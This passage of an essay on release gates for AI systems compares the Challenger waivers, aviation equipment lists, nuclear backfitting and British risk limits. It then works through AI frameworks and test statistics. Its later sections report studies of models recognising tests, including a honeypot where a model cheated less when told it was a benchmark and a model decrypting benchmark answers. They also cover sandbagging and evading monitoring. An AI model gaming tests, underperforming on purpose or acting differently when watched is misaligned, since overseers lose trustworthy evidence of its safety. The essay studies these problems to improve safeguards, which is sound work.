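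The precedents were weaker evidence than they seemed. If each flight had a 1 in 25 chance of ending in disaster, the shuttle's first 24 flights would still all have returned safely about 38% of the time. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette. Vaughan objects that the engineers relied on analysis as well as luck. They did, but their analysis had already failed once, when the nozzle ring eroded by almost double the predicted maximum.

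If Vaughan is right, careful paperwork protects less than one would hope. The hospital's medical director could sign a 90-day waiver for the rollback, see no harm in that time, and cite that as a reason to renew the waiver. Threatening her with punishment might not help either. *Rational choice situated action and the social control of organizations*, which draws on Vaughan's Challenger research, argues that deterrence fails when people no longer see their actions as deviant.

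Peter Meiksins, another sociologist, finds most of her account persuasive but doubts that it rules out misconduct (*Review of The Challenger Launch Decision*, 1997). He objects that she too often infers good faith from the fact that people followed the procedures, which assumes what she has to prove. He also notes that she had relatively limited access to events inside Thiokol. Its engineers recommended against launching as soon as NASA asked. This was extremely unusual, and they did it without hard data, so they may have been more worried beforehand than the formal record suggests.

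Some of the Commission's evidence supports him. In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly wrote to a vice president of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight. Vaughan may be right that "catastrophe", which Boisjoly used in the same memo, was a standard engineering category, but "fear" was not. Robert Ebeling, a manager at Thiokol, opened a report that October with the word "HELP!" and later testified that he had wanted to stop shipping motors. NASA staff also did not follow every rule. NASA required managers to report launch constraints to the shuttle program office, but managers at Marshall did not do so.

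The remedy depends on who was right. If managers hid a danger they understood, a more senior or independent signer should help. If they sincerely believed that the joint was safe, the next signer up might read the same summary and agree. NASA's reforms mostly addressed the first problem. In 2003 it lost another shuttle, Columbia, after foam from the fuel tank struck a wing. Foam strikes had become routine in much the same way as O-ring damage, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*. Vaughan largely wrote the chapter of the accident report that draws this parallel, so it isn't quite independent support for her theory. The Columbia investigators wanted an independent technical authority to control both the requirements and any waivers to them, which would have taken the decision away from the shuttle program.

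### Aviation: deciding in advance which parts may be broken

Airliners often fly with something broken, and the people at the gate do not have to work out whether that is safe. Section 91.213 of the US aviation regulations (14 CFR) prohibits taking off with broken instruments or equipment unless the aircraft has an approved minimum equipment list and the flight follows its conditions. The list names the equipment that may be out of order, and any other part that affects airworthiness must work. Some smaller aircraft may use a simpler procedure, and airlines must meet additional requirements.

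The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first approves a master list for each type of aircraft. An airline then writes its own version, which may be stricter but not looser, and the FAA approves that too. An entry can have conditions attached, such as an extra check before each flight or a ban on flying into ice. These conditions are compensating controls, but the airline and the regulator agreed on them before anything broke.

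Each entry also has a repair deadline:

| Repair category | Time allowed |
| --- | --- |
| A | Set separately for each item |
| B | 3 days |
| C | 10 days |
| D | 120 days |

The day the crew or mechanics record the fault does not count towards the deadline. The FAA can authorise an airline to extend a B or C deadline once, if the airline reports the extension. Mulloy, by contrast, could renew his waivers before every flight as long as he found the reasons convincing.

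Three groups of equipment may not be on the list. The first is equipment that the aircraft's certification requires and that is essential for safe operation under all conditions. The second is equipment that must work under an airworthiness directive, which is an FAA order to correct an unsafe condition, unless the directive allows otherwise. The third is equipment that the regulations require for a particular kind of operation, such as flying at night.

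The captain can refuse an aircraft that the list allows but can't accept one that it forbids. However, the FAA may issue a special flight permit for an aircraft that fails its airworthiness requirements but can still fly safely, for instance to reach a repair base. Such flights normally carry no passengers. In an emergency in the air, the captain may break any of the general flight rules as far as the emergency requires, and must send the FAA a written report if it asks for one. This power is close to what the hospital would need for an emergency that nobody foresaw when setting its floor. The captain's power applies only once the aircraft is flying, so nobody can use it to get a late flight off the ground.

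The safety of airline travel is weak evidence of how well equipment lists work, because so many other things contribute to it. The crash of a Spanair MD-82 at Madrid in August 2008 is more informative about their weaknesses. The crew had returned from the runway because the heater on a temperature probe was running on the ground, when it should have been off. The list allowed the aircraft to fly with the heater disconnected if the crew did not expect ice, so a mechanic disconnected it. The pilots then tried to take off without extending the flaps, the alarm that should have warned them did not sound, and 154 people died.

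Spanish investigators could not establish why the alarm had failed, but a fault in a single relay might explain both the silent alarm and the running heater. If so, the mechanic had treated a symptom. The list covered whether the aircraft could fly without a heater, but not what else might be wrong if the heater was behaving oddly. A hospital that launched its agent despite a known fault would have the same difficulty. Running without one of the log's fields might be safe, for example, but not if the field is empty because the agent is reading the wrong patient's record.

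### Nuclear power: when cost may count

US nuclear regulation restricts which reasons can justify a decision. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) orders the owner of a licensed plant to add equipment or change its procedures, it calls this backfitting. Its backfit rule, 10 CFR 50.109, generally requires it to show that the change would substantially increase protection and that the benefit justifies the cost.

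The cost test does not apply to a change that is necessary for "adequate protection" of public health and safety. The NRC must order such a change whatever it costs. If several methods would achieve adequate protection, the owner can normally choose among them. If the NRC has to prescribe one, it may consider cost when choosing among them. The hospital could likewise require a rollback whatever it costs, while letting its engineers look for the cheapest one that works.

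This division came out of a lawsuit. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, challenged the NRC's 1985 version of the rule, and in 1987 a federal appeals court in Washington struck it down because it was unclear about when the NRC would consider cost. The court held that the Atomic Energy Act bars the NRC from weighing cost when it decides what adequate protection requires, but allows it to do so for measures that go further. The NRC rewrote the rule in 1988. The group sued again, arguing among other things that the NRC had to define "adequate protection". In 1989 the court upheld the new rule and let the NRC judge adequacy case by case.

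The lack of a definition gives the NRC discretion over where the floor lies. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, it ordered US plants to prepare backup equipment for a prolonged loss of power, and treated this as necessary for adequate protection. Its staff also recommended filters on the emergency vents of some reactors, but treated these as an improvement that had to pass the cost test. Their numerical estimates did not justify the cost, so they relied partly on benefits they could not quantify. The commissioners did not require the filters.

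Plant owners can't waive NRC requirements, but they can ask the NRC for an exemption. It may grant one in special circumstances, which can include unusually high costs. However high the costs, the exemption must be lawful and create no undue risk to public health and safety. In an emergency, staff may depart from the plant's licence conditions if they need to act immediately to protect the public and see no adequate alternative that the conditions allow. A licensed senior operator, at minimum, must approve the departure. Staff need this power partly because a reactor can still be dangerous after it is shut down, since its fuel still needs cooling.

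The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio is evidence that cost can still influence the decision. In 2001 the NRC wanted plants at risk of a certain kind of cracking to inspect their reactors by the end of the year. Its staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down for the inspection, but the owner asked for more time and the NRC let the plant run until February 2002. Workers then discovered that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner financial loss. The NRC's chairman rejected that conclusion.

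No US commercial reactor has had a meltdown since the partial one at Three Mile Island in 1979, but meltdowns are too rare for this to show how much the backfit rule contributed. Davis-Besse shows that barring officials from relying on a particular reason has limited effect when they can reach the same result by finding that the plant is safe enough for a few more weeks.

### Britain: a numerical limit with an exception

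The British Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, set out a different scheme in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). The scheme divides risks into three regions by how likely they are to kill a particular person in a year.

| Region | Yearly risk of death | What the operator must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unacceptable | Above about 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | Reduce the risk or stop, unless there are exceptional reasons to continue |
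| Tolerable | Between those limits and about 1 in a million | Keep reducing the risk until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth |
| Broadly acceptable | Below about 1 in a million | Maintain ordinary precautions |

In the middle region, cost counts, but safety is given more weight. Suppose a safeguard costs £3 million and would prevent harm valued at £2 million. It would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but a British operator would probably have to install it because £3 million is not grossly more than £2 million. In the top region, the benefits of the activity are not supposed to count at all. But HSE allows exceptions for "exceptional reasons", so its upper limit is, strictly speaking, a waivable control with a very strong presumption against waivers.

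The American and British floors are each flexible in a different way. The US duty of adequate protection has no exception for cost, but it also has no fixed level. The British limit is a number, but HSE treats it as a guideline and allows an exception. As with launch waivers, the party that wants to go ahead normally supplies the risk estimate, although here the regulator reviews it.

There is little evidence about how well the upper limit works, because the risks of ordinary work fall far below it. In recent years accidents have killed about 0.4 in every 100,000 British workers annually, which is 250 times lower than the limit of 1 in 1,000. Even unusually dangerous jobs are mostly under the limit. In practice, safety depends mostly on the duty to keep reducing risks in the middle region.

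### How far the comparison goes

A regulator can allow an airline an equipment list because thousands of similar aircraft have flown with the same lamp or pump out of order, and mechanics have recorded what happened. There have been too few meltdowns to calculate their probability directly, but nuclear engineers can estimate it from the failure rates of pumps, valves and generators. Nobody has comparable figures for the safeguards on a new AI model, so a limit such as 1 in 10,000 a year would give a false impression of precision. The shuttle also had a short record, with only 24 earlier flights, so it is a closer comparison for AI than an airliner is.

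Aircraft and reactors also keep roughly the same design for decades. The FAA can spend years improving the master list for one aircraft type, and the list stays useful. An AI developer may replace its model within months, and the new model may use the same software tools differently. The hospital could still keep a list for the parts that stay the same, such as the log and the stop button, but it would have to retest the model's behaviour after each replacement.

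Airlines and nuclear plants answer to a regulator that can ground the aircraft or shut down the plant. In the shuttle program, NASA itself wrote the requirements, ran the flights and granted the waivers. An AI developer with a voluntary safety policy is in much the same position as NASA. It can adopt a deadline like the three-day repair limit in an aircraft equipment list, but it has no equivalent of the FAA inspector to enforce it.

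Kierans and colleagues describe a disagreement over how much AI governance should borrow from these industries. Some people would transfer the existing controls with only small changes. Others have found that methods for finding hazards in aircraft and medical devices also work on machine-learning systems, but only with continuous monitoring after deployment. Kierans and colleagues prefer to choose a different model for each kind of harm. They point out that some risks of advanced AI arise during development, and that companies may use their most capable systems internally for long periods before releasing them. A check before take-off is early enough for an aircraft, because a broken part can do little damage in the hangar, but a developer that applies its floor only on release day may already have been running the system for months.

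## Which requirements belong in the floor?

An airliner may not take off with broken equipment that is essential for safe operation under all conditions, however well everything else works. AI has no agreed test of this kind. Whoever writes a release floor must decide which harms are serious enough to justify banning waivers, and then which safeguards must work before launch.

### OpenAI's five tests for choosing harms

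OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy on severe risks from its most capable models. OpenAI "tracks" a risk, meaning that it measures the relevant capability and prepares safeguards in advance, only if the risk passes all five of these tests:

| Test | What it requires | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plausible | Someone can describe a causal path from the AI capability to a severe harm | Fears with no such path |
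| Measurable | OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations that closely track the potential for the harm | Dangers that nobody can yet test for |
| Severe | Thousands of people could die or suffer grave injury, or the economic damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars | Most fraud, privacy breaches and accidents |
| Net new | Nobody could cause the harm at that scale, at that cost or with those skills using older tools, such as those of 2021 | Harms that people could already cause as easily |
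| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to remedy it | Slow harms that society has time to correct |

The plausibility test requires a path to harm but no estimate of its probability, so OpenAI can track a kind of attack that has never happened. The severity test is much harder to pass. If a hospital agent killed a hundred patients, the harm would fall far short of the threshold, and OpenAI leaves harms of that size to its other safety work.

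The fixed date in the "net new" test is useful because the test compares each model with the tools of 2021, so small increases in danger add up across releases. If a developer compared each model only with the one before, every release might seem to add just a little danger. NASA came to accept more and more O-ring damage in a similar way, by treating its earlier decisions as precedents.

Three risks meet OpenAI's criteria for tracking: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI puts five more in "research categories", which it studies but does not track in the same way. They are long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberately underperforming in tests), autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI says these five either need more research before anyone can measure them rigorously, or cause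 no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against the tracked risks.

Persuasion is not on either list. The framework's first version had a critical threshold for content that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company now handles persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi agrees that society is partly responsible for resisting persuasion, but denies that this excuses OpenAI from tracking it. The objection seems right for a model near the old threshold, because the people it could manipulate would struggle to organise a response.

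The tests may change. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework its foundation for managing the most serious risks. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by August the company was rewriting the framework because its model Astra had neared a critical cyber threshold. Google DeepMind (2025) also selects by severity. It narrowed the definitions of its critical capability levels to the threats that need the strictest governance, and in April 2026 it added separate "tracked" levels in some domains.

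### A wider list of intolerable risks

Newman and colleagues propose thresholds in eight categories and want governments, academics and civil society to help set them. Three of the categories resemble the risks that developers already watch: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and model autonomy. The other five are persuasion, deception, toxicity, discrimination and socioeconomic disruption.

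They also recommend a margin of safety, because a test can understate what a model will do in use. They cite a study in which a team of AI agents scored 4.3 times as high as a single agent on a test involving software vulnerabilities. A developer that tests one agent at a time could therefore conclude that a model is well below a threshold that users will soon cross by running agents in teams.

The wider list covers harms that OpenAI's tests miss, though some of them would be difficult to turn into hard gates. A developer can measure some kinds of discrimination before launch, but socioeconomic disruption depends on what thousands of firms do with a model afterwards, so no test of the model alone could predict it.

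### Safeguards that other safeguards need

Once the harms are chosen, the writer must still decide which controls go in the floor. The dependency test includes a control if other safeguards fail without it. Logging, monitoring and shutdown are the obvious candidates. Judging by severity alone would leave logging out, because a missing log injures nobody. But without the log, monitoring software has nothing to read, the hospital can't identify which orders to recall in a rollback, and investigators can't work out what went wrong.

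Shared dependencies can make a set of safeguards much weaker than it seems. Suppose monitoring misses 1 harmful order in 100, and the rollback fails to recall 1 in 100. If these failures are independent, 1 harmful order in 10,000 gets past both. But if both safeguards rely on the same log, and it omits 1 harmful order in 200, at least 1 in 200 gets past both, or at least 50 times as many.

*VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to AI agents used in drug development. Specialists interviewed for the paper regarded observability as a prerequisite for trusting an agent, controlling it and reviewing what it did. The paper's framework therefore requires basic controls before anyone validates the agent's behaviour. These include traceable actions, least-privilege access and a fail-safe way to interrupt the agent.

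OpenAI uses the idea of dependency, although it is not one of the company's five tests. In its entry on cyberattacks, OpenAI warns that a model able to get around monitoring and sandboxing (confinement to an isolated environment) could compromise the company's ability to track and mitigate every other risk. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on AI capability in *People must remain in control of the future*. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, they want the criteria for passing the first limit to focus on whether people can still monitor the models, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as capability grows.

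The floor should include a control only if its failure would disable several safeguards while the agent kept running. A looser dependency test would also admit ordinary infrastructure, because every safeguard needs electricity, a network and trained staff. The hospital's power supply, for example, needs no gate if a power cut would stop the agent along with its log.

### Why a good average is not enough

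Even a well-chosen list of requirements can fail if someone averages the results, because a high score can then make up for a low one. That is reasonable when one good thing can replace another, as when a shopper might accept a slower car because it is cheaper. But an excellent manual doesn't help a patient if nobody can recall a wrong order for that patient. Averaging also encourages a team to work on whichever score is easiest to raise, so the team may improve the documentation and leave the rollback broken.

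The ProofAgent Index, Bousetouane's readiness score for AI agents, limits this kind of compensation by taking a geometric mean, which a hard block then caps below the bar for review. If E, Q, C and G are the scores for behaviour, context, compliance and governance, and a, b, c and d are their weights, the formula for the mean is:

raw score = (E^a × Q^b × C^c × G^d)^(1 ÷ (a + b + c + d))

With equal weights, this is the fourth root of the product. Here is how an agent with scores of 95, 95, 95 and 30 would fare against an illustrative bar of 70:

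| Rule | Result | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary average | 78.75 | Passes |
| Geometric mean | About 71.2 | Passes |
| Geometric mean, capped at 69 by a hard block | 69 | Blocked |
| Minimum rule (the lowest score must reach the bar) | 30 | Blocked |

The ordinary average would pass this agent even if its fourth score were zero. Under the geometric mean, the fourth score could fall to just over 28 and the agent would still pass. The cap stops the agent only if the problem behind the 30 is on the list of hard blocks, such as a tool-use breach or an unresolved governance finding. A minimum rule needs no such list, but it can be crude. It rejects an agent with three scores of 100 and one of 69 while accepting an agent with 70 on everything.

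The evidence for the index is limited and comes from its vendor's own researcher. Bousetouane tested 12 configurations, combining two fields (healthcare and finance), three strengths of model, and either weak or fuller instructions and guardrails. The vendor's software scored each configuration on 25 test turns, then marked it pass or fail on 10 turns with different adversarial traps. Eight configurations failed. When each failing configuration was paired with each passing one, the failing one had the lower index score in about 98% of pairs. Nobody checked the scores against failures in real use.

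The validation did not test the cap. Bousetouane set it at 64, but all six blocked configurations had raw scores below 57, so the cap never lowered a score. He reports that adding it improved the ranking from 97% to 98%, but the published scores can't produce that difference. He also reports only 80% for behaviour scores alone, but those scores perfectly separate the configurations in his table, where every passing one scored at least 96 and every failing one scored about 52 or less.

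Two failures in the same table are a good argument against letting high scores on some dimensions offset low scores on others. A weak model with good paperwork scored 48 on behaviour in finance and 52 in healthcare. High marks for context, compliance and governance raised its totals to about 70 and 80, so the index rated both configurations "ready with caveats", and both then failed. Requiring at least 65 on every dimension, the index's own threshold for review, would have sorted all 12 configurations correctly. This result was found after the fact in a very small sample, but it is what one would expect if paperwork can't replace safe behaviour.

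### Two other ways to stop compensation

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a machine-readable licence for each deployment, based on scores from 0 to 100 for risk, alignment, effects on third parties, control and auditability. Its minimum rule requires every score in high-risk settings to reach a threshold set for that field and jurisdiction. Where human safety is at stake, the lower end of each score's confidence interval must also reach the threshold. If the threshold is 70, for example, a score of 75 ± 8 fails because the true value could be as low as 67.

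The proposal has gaps. Saparning defines the risk score as the probability and severity of harm, yet his formula approves systems with high scores, so it works only if someone reverses the scale. He would allow weighted averages for low-risk administrative uses. For national security, he suggests a ranking in which control and auditability outweigh everything else. The best system in a ranking may still be unacceptable, so a ranking alone is not a floor. He reports no trial of the scheme.

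VITAL has a "patient floor rule", which prevents compensation at an earlier stage, when a team decides how risky a use is. The risk score is

R = A × reversibility × transparency × patient impact

where A runs from 1, for an agent that only retrieves information, to 10, for one that changes its own behaviour over time. The other three terms are multipliers. Direct patient care has a multiplier of 3, and actions that are easy to reverse and easy to understand have multipliers of 1.

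The hospital's agent falls outside VITAL's intended field, but scoring it illustrates the rule. An agent that makes recommendations in context has an A of 6. With a working rollback and a clear record, it scores 6 × 1 × 1 × 3 = 18, which is "High". The patient floor rule raises this to "Very High", because Burugupalli and colleagues don't want low autonomy to hide a danger to patients. They also base A on what the agent could do if a control failed. If the hospital's agent could send orders to the pharmacy without confirmation, A would be at least 7 and the class would be "Critical".

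The paper describes the multipliers as illustrative. Its patient floor rule sets a minimum risk class, not a condition for launch, so a critical system needs more evidence but may still go live. This rule could decide which systems face a release floor, and Saparning's rule would then decide whether they pass.

### Sorting the hospital's controls

The hospital can't use OpenAI's tests unchanged. Its severity test has to cover serious injury to a single patient. The hospital should also drop the "net new" test, since medication errors are an old problem that it still has to prevent. A workable rule would put a control in the floor if staff can test it clearly before launch and its failure could seriously injure a patient or disable other safeguards. Under the argument for precommitment, a team should also normally be able to meet the requirement if it tries.

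| Control | Serious injury if it fails? | Clear test? | Do other safeguards need it? | Place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinician confirms every order | Yes | In part | Yes | Floor, reworded |
| Access only to the assigned patient | Yes | Yes | No | Floor |
| Working stop and rollback | Yes | Yes | Yes | Floor |
| Log of every action | Not directly | Yes | Yes | Floor |
| Limit on harmful orders | Yes | Yes | Yes | Floor |
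| Response-time target | Rarely | Yes | No | Waivable |
| Second-language manual | Rarely | Yes | No | Waivable |
| Quarterly bias review | Possibly | No | No | Waivable, with one part moved to the floor |

Other safeguards depend on the limit on harmful orders, because a clinician who faces too many bad drafts will start to miss them. The manual would become part of the floor if some staff could not stop the agent without it.

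It is hard to decide whether clinician confirmation belongs in the floor, because software can verify that someone clicked "confirm" but not that they read the order. Burugupalli and colleagues consider human review effective only if the reviewer has enough information, authority and time to prevent the harm. A clinician who sees a plausible dose may be unable to tell that the agent overlooked an allergy in the record. If the floor required only that a clinician confirm every order, a hospital could pass with one exhausted doctor approving hundreds of drafts an hour. The hospital's floor should therefore require that the software never sends an unconfirmed order, that the screen shows the allergies and current medicines beside each draft, and that clinicians catch a stated share of faulty drafts planted in a trial.

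The bias review has the opposite problem. Biased suggestions could do grave harm, for instance if the agent regularly suggested too little pain relief for one group of patients. But completing the review doesn't show that the agent is unbiased, and before the first launch there is no quarter of use to examine. Making the review a hard gate would delay the agent for a document without protecting anyone.

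Part of the worry is measurable, however. Suppose the limit on harmful orders is 0.1%. If the agent's rate is 0.05% for 90% of patients and 0.35% for the other 10%, the overall rate is 0.08% and the agent passes, although one group faces three and a half times the permitted risk. The hospital should apply the limit to each large patient group separately, which stops good results for most patients from offsetting bad results for a few. The review can remain waivable and look for subtler patterns once the agent is in use.

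### Grave risks that nobody can measure

The main dispute over what a floor should contain is about the measurability test, and the test's defenders have a strong practical case. If a floor forbids "dangerously persuasive" models and nobody has a test for that, the people at the launch meeting have to decide what "dangerously" means, and they can approve almost anything without a waiver. If they instead treat missing evidence as a failure, no model can pass, and the company will soon remove the requirement.

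The drawback is that even an enormous risk can fail the test. OpenAI lists nuclear threats among its research categories, for example, though a nuclear attack would clearly be severe. Leaving a risk out of the floor because no evaluation exists for it treats ignorance as a pass, when a floor is supposed to fail closed. It also gives developers a reason to put off building evaluations, since that delays the gate. OpenAI says it will develop evaluations for its research categories and review them periodically, but a fixed deadline would do more to correct this incentive.

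A risk can also stop being measurable. If models learn to underperform in safety tests (sandbagging), a low score no longer means low capability. OpenAI suggests finding test methods that overcome sandbagging or using a conservative upper bound on the model's true ability. Developers could use upper bounds for other poorly measured dangers too, by assuming that a model has a capability until they have good evidence that it does not. This would lead to unnecessary safeguards and some false blocks.

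Another option is to measure general capability instead of specific dangers. OpenAI's November proposal would base capability limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, combined with other evaluations. This could catch a model whose specific dangers nobody had foreseen. But InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The figures OpenAI has published come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them, and a hard gate based on them would depend largely on trusting the developer.

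Whether a requirement can be measured is a good test of whether it should be a hard gate, but a risk can deserve safeguards even if nobody can measure it directly. A developer can still put monitoring, access limits and a working shutdown in the floor, because staff can test those whatever the model can do. These controls help only while the developer runs the model. Once the developer publishes the weights, it can't switch off every copy, so someone has to judge before release whether the remaining risk from dangers without a test is acceptable.

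## What evidence shows that a floor has been met?

The hospital's floor requires that fewer than 0.1% of the agent's orders be harmful. Staff can't observe that rate directly, so they have to estimate it by running test orders and counting the harmful ones. The gate is therefore only as reliable as the test. A poor test will let unsafe systems through (false passes) or stop safe ones (false blocks).

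### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

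p ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the statistical rule of three, after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is under 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, while 300 such trials show only that it is below about 1%.

Now suppose the agent's true rate is 0.05%, half the limit. The hospital would want to launch this agent, but its chance of a clean run is 0.9995^3000, or about 22%, so the test would block it about 78% of the time.

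The 95% means that a system with a true rate of 0.1% or more has at most a 5% chance of passing. It is not the probability that a system that passed is safe. If nine in ten submitted systems had a true rate of 0.1% and the rest had a rate of 0.05%, about two-thirds of those that passed would have the higher rate.

### Blocking fewer safe systems

More trials don't help if the rule still demands a clean run. An agent that got through 10,000 trials without a failure would have shown a rate below 0.03%, but one with a true rate of 0.05% would manage this less than 1% of the time. Extra trials reduce false blocks only if the rule also permits some failures:

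| Failures permitted | Trials needed | Chance that an agent at 0.05% passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 31% |
| 5 | 10,550 | 57% |
| 10 | 17,000 | 76% |

In every row, an agent with a true failure rate of 0.1% has at most about a 5% chance of passing. If a pharmacist needs three minutes to check each draft order, 3,000 trials take 150 hours of the pharmacist's time and 17,000 take 850.

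The hospital has to set the number of permitted failures before testing starts. If the team runs 3,000 trials, sees one failure and then decides that one is acceptable, an agent with a 0.1% failure rate has about a 20% chance of passing. Repeating the test until a run has no failures is worse, because the same agent has a better than even chance of at least one such run in 14 attempts. A team may start again after a real repair, since the repaired agent is a different system, but the record should include every run.

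A safety margin built into the system raises its chance of passing the test, while a margin built into the limit lowers it. An agent built to fail 0.01% of the time, a tenth of the 0.1% limit, has about a 74% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. If the hospital tightens the limit to 0.05% in case its test is easier than real use, the same agent must complete 6,000 trials without a failure, and its chance of passing drops to about 55%.

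Applying the 0.1% limit separately to ten groups of patients takes 30,000 clean trials, and each group adds another chance of a false block. The method is unworkable for catastrophes. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) also uses 0.1% as an example of an acceptable threshold, but for the probability that a system causes a catastrophe at any time during its deployment. If the system handles a million requests in that time, the risk per request can be only about one in a billion, and showing that would take three billion clean trials.

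### Trials that don't resemble use

The rule of three assumes independent trials drawn from the same conditions as real use. Suppose staff make 3,000 test orders by rewording each of 100 patient records 30 times. If the agent treats all 30 versions of a record alike, staff have effectively run only 100 independent trials, and zero failures shows only that the failure rate is below about 3%.

Some inputs, which Clymer and colleagues call black swans, are too rare to turn up in testing but common enough to occur in use. If one prescription in 20,000 makes the agent order a fatal dose, 3,000 random trials will miss the problem about 86% of the time. At 1,000 orders a day, the agent would order a fatal dose about every three weeks. It would still be well within its 0.1% limit, so the floor needs a separate requirement for failures that are likely to kill.

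People who want a system to fail deliberately look for inputs that will make it fail. If one prompt in 10,000 gets past a model's safeguards, 3,000 trials will probably not include it, but 50,000 attempts by users almost certainly will, and whoever finds it can share it. An average failure rate is therefore nearly meaningless for misuse. Clymer and colleagues note that the evaluators' search for jailbreaks has to be compared with the combined effort of all users.

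Test writers can also miss important cases. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes an agent at a Vietnamese bank that screened new customers for money laundering. In a trial run, it handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a faulty rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. Simulated tests then exposed the rule. The paper's method generates such tests from structured descriptions of an industry's regulations. Across four industries, its tests still covered only 48.3% of the regulatory requirements, compared with 33.1% for tests built around invented users.

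### Models that recognise a test

Unlike an aircraft part, a language model may behave differently because it is being inspected. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites 2025 work that found that models can often do this and that larger models do it better.

A model that recognises a test does not necessarily look safer in it. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in real use at OpenAI. The test measured whether an agent respects warnings it meets during a long task. The real cases were similar situations found in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according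 to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). In 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested.

The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain much of the gap. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they wrongly guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions. When Hsu and Arnesen told the models only that this was an evaluation, the success rate did not change significantly. Naming the right objective raised it substantially, and naming the wrong one lowered it substantially.

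A hard gate based on this test would have wrongly blocked some releases. It would also have been easy to manipulate, since a developer could raise the score by making the purpose obvious. The study matched test cases to real ones only approximately, and it covered only six models from one company.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment with a honeypot, a task that offers an easy way to cheat. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice did the work in a couple of days, reports this comparison for a single environment and calls the results very tentative. But if other tests have the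 same effect, a model could pass a gate because it knew that it was being tested.

In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that the system card (the published safety report) for Claude Mythos 5.2 gives neither the direction nor the size of the change in behaviour when the model recognises a test. Readers therefore can't correct the safety results for it. For the card, an AI investigator looked for signs of test recognition inside the model, and a second model scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the recognition had shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

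The measurements also depend on the method. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of model used to generate the "real use" transcripts accounted for 11.25% of the variation in results and could change which model ranked as most aware of being tested. Prompts that drew out recognition well in one model did little better than chance in others. Researchers also disagree about how this awareness affects behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that saying they are being tested has little effect on what reasoning models do.

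A model's recognition that it is being tested can distort tests of ability as well as tests of behaviour. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model recognised a web-search benchmark and decrypted its answers, which would make it look more capable than it was. Sandbagging makes a model look less capable. This is more dangerous in a safety test, because a model passes a test for dangerous abilities by failing the task. If every result depends on whether the model recognised the test, 3,000 clean trials provide about as much evidence as one.

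As a partial check, Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers train the model on human demonstrations of the dangerous task and see whether it still fails. If it does, inability is a much more likely explanation than reluctance. The check works only if the demonstrations cover the strategies the model might use.

### Deciding when the evidence is weak

The conservative upper bound that OpenAI suggests for sandbagging also works for failure rates. An agent with no failures in 1,000 trials would count as failing 0.3% of the time. OpenAI was similarly cautious with Astra in August 2026, when it extended a monitoring rule to all use of the model with tools after concluding that Astra *might* have critical cyber abilities.

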